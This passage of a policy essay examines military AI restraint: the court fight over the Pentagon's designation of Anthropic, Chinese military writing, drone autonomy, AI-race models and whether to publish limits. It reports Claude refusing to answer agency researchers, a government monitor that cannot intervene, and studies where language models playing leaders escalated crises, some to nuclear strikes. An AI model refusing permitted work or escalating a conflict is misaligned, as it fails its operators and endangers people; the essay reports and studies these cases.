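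On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law behind this designation requires no hostile intent, and that the department could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency. The California court had noted, about the same incident, that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

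In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation stands for now. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

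Both sides have used Claude's unreliability as an argument. Anthropic said the model was too unreliable to kill without supervision. At the hearing in May, one judge who later joined the majority called it "unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company. A model's unpredictability seems a better reason to test it, or to use a different one, than to object to a limit on its use.

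The Pentagon's supporters have a stronger argument about control. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a supplier able to withhold technology, or attach conditions to it, can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. For example, a commander might learn during a battle that the terms of service forbid the next step. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials replied that companies can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get them excluded.

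A rival should not treat a supplier's limits as commitments by the state. The Pentagon could have written the same two limits into its own policy while refusing to accept them from a company. Instead, it demanded freedom for every lawful use, so its limits depend on the law, and no American law bans autonomous weapons. The dispute probably made American restraint look less certain to Beijing, whatever the Pentagon plans to do with Claude.

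The public order in the court case also describes how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. According to the order, a monitor in the government version scores prompts for risk but can't intervene. These details go beyond what the strategy discloses about testing, but they include no error rate or test condition that an enemy could use.

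### Chinese views of unreliable AI

Chinese military writers have many of the same worries about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET study, examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists. The writers complained of poor data, inadequate testing and systems that soldiers couldn't trust. Many thought China was behind the United States, and some feared that AI could escalate a crisis.

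China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have little combat data. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, lists data from two decades of operations among America's main advantages. A Chinese ministry that published its test results might reveal that it had trained its systems mostly on its own exercises. It would therefore have a reason to say little about its testing even if the tests were thorough.

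These writers describe obstacles for China to overcome, not reasons to stay out of the race. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS report, found that Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for people to follow. If they still do, they may think armies will eventually have to give up human approval of each strike.

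The Chinese evidence supports the distinction between the two kinds of rule. Officers who distrust their own AI have good reason to test it, whatever the Americans do. They have less reason to accept a rule that slows them down, especially after reading in an American strategy that speed wins. However, this evidence comes from journal articles rather than orders, and writers can criticise the technology more freely than the army's plans for it.

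### Ukraine and the Middle East

In Ukraine, pilots usually steer attack drones by a video link, which jamming often cuts in the last few hundred metres before the target. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that tracks the target the pilot chose and flies the drone the rest of the way without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, reports that such autonomy can raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures do not appear to come from controlled trials, and drone makers have an interest in high numbers.

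Even if the real improvement is half as large, no army at war would give it up unilaterally. An army could keep the improvement under a rule that a person must choose the target, since the pilot does so before jamming cuts the link, but it would lose most of the gain under a rule that a person must be able to stop the drone until it hits. If a government publicly promises "human control" without saying which rule it means, its rival will probably notice that the promise still allows the software.

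The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in April 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently.

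If the officers' account is right, the rule that a person approves each strike stayed in place, but the approvals involved less and less scrutiny. The invented state's 30-second minimum would at least let its own auditors see such a decline, though 30 seconds isn't much better than 20.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that American forces used Claude in operations in the Iran war even after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Michael told CNBC in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" at that time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Courts are among the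 bodies that might catch a government breaking its own rules, but they tend to defer to it most in wartime, when it is most tempted to break them.

### What rivals learn about each other in a race

Researchers have used two formal models to examine whether information makes a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. If the winner took precautions *s*, the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 − *s*. A team's *enmity* is how much it minds a rival winning safely.

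With two teams that would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill ranges from 0 to 1 | Skill ranges from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

Knowing skill levels can be dangerous because teams that know they are nearly equal keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other. If both levels of skill are public and each team minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster, the leader can safely match its precautions only to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. "Racing to the Precipice" concludes that danger generally rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. But if the teams mind a rival's victory only half as much as a disaster, and skill ranges from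 0 to 0.5, a team that knows both levels of skill is safer than one that knows only its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, explains why the effect can go either way. The paper compares the same three states of knowledge but adds luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. It calls a race more *decisive* when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are revealed, rivals can relax if they discover that they are far apart, but they compete harder if they discover that they are close.

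The first model, the most decisive kind of race, shows both effects. A team with a skill of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, that knows only its own skill does best by taking 40% of the possible precautions. It cuts this to 5% if it learns that its rival's skill is 0.75, and raises it to 70% if it learns that its rival's skill is 0.1. A ministry that reveals how well its drones work can't be sure whether its rival will take more or fewer precautions unless it already knows how good the rival's drones are.

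Sharing a safety practice, by contrast, tells the rival about precautions instead of skill. Suppose again that skill ranges from 0 to 1, and that neither team knows either team's skill, so both take half the possible precautions. One team then binds itself to take all of them, and the other believes it. The second team no longer has to skip as many precautions to win, so its best choice rises to about 82% of them. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The careful team wins a third of the time instead of half, but all its wins are safe, so its chance of a safe victory rises from 25% to 33%.

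If the rival didn't believe the promise and went on taking half the precautions, the careful team would win only one time in eight. Full precautions therefore benefit the team only if the rival hears of and believes them. If the team had to keep its precautions private, it would go back to taking half. Such a promise isn't a unilateral commitment, even though the team asks for nothing in return, because it depends on changing what the rival does.

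Unlike these teams, real armies field many systems over many years, usually no single system wins everything, and an accident with a targeting system hurts some people much more than others. The models therefore apply better to a race for one decisive technology than to drones. They also treat skill and precautions as separate, but a targeting system's error rate reflects both, so a state that publishes a low rate may lead a nearly equal rival to rush.

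### Whether a published limit helps the enemy

Defence officials who oppose publishing limits have a strong case when a limit concerns speed. An enemy can plan its attacks around a published review time and build a force to act faster than that. The state could then abandon the rule, but its officers would have trained for years to work within it. Switching to automatic approval in the first week of a war would be risky because the state would not yet know whether it works.

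Officials also fear that they alone will obey the rule, since an enemy without a free press or independent courts can more easily break its own rule. Withdrawing the rule in a crisis would send a signal, perhaps of a coming attack, so a government might keep a harmful rule for too long. For these reasons, even officials who care about safety may follow the rule strictly but prefer not to announce it.

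Those who favour restraint reply that unreliable AI is a military weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that fielding AI too quickly without safeguards can expose vulnerabilities that an adversary could exploit. It is also easy to overestimate the time saved by skipping a test. If an army fields a system a month early but then has to ground it for three months because it hit a friendly convoy, the army loses two months overall.

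Fujimoto and Benz add that military AI probably shares the weaknesses of other AI. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate early on, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, better reasoning didn't remove such behaviour. Those models are now old, and simulated crises differ from real ones, but a general would want to see the same test on a current model before taking its advice.

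Advocates of restraint have a weaker case when they say that it brings little military disadvantage. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is a small burden for a government that wants people to decide anyway, and so is a reliability test short enough to finish before the system is needed. But requiring human approval for every shot is a serious burden when a ship faces a hundred incoming drones, as is requiring a live radio link over a jammed battlefield. Advocates who deny this will not persuade officers who have faced such conditions, and may fail to persuade them to accept the less burdensome rules as well.

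So the officials' objection applies to only some of the invented state's rules. Learning that the state's targeting systems must pass a reliability test doesn't help an enemy outpace it, provided the announcement leaves out how long the testing takes. But an enemy could exploit the 30-second review, and the state may drop it in a war. The state could publish the requirement for human approval and keep the minimum review time secret. It should also say whether the requirement holds in wartime, because a rival that sees the state abandon a rule it called unconditional will have reason to doubt its promise about nuclear launch too.

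If the state would keep human approval of strikes in a war only as long as its rival did, it can say so too. This gives the rival a reason to keep human approval, which an unconditional commitment would not. But each side would want to know during the fighting whether the other's officers were still approving strikes. With the best method anyone has proposed for checking this, Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records, they would find out only months later.
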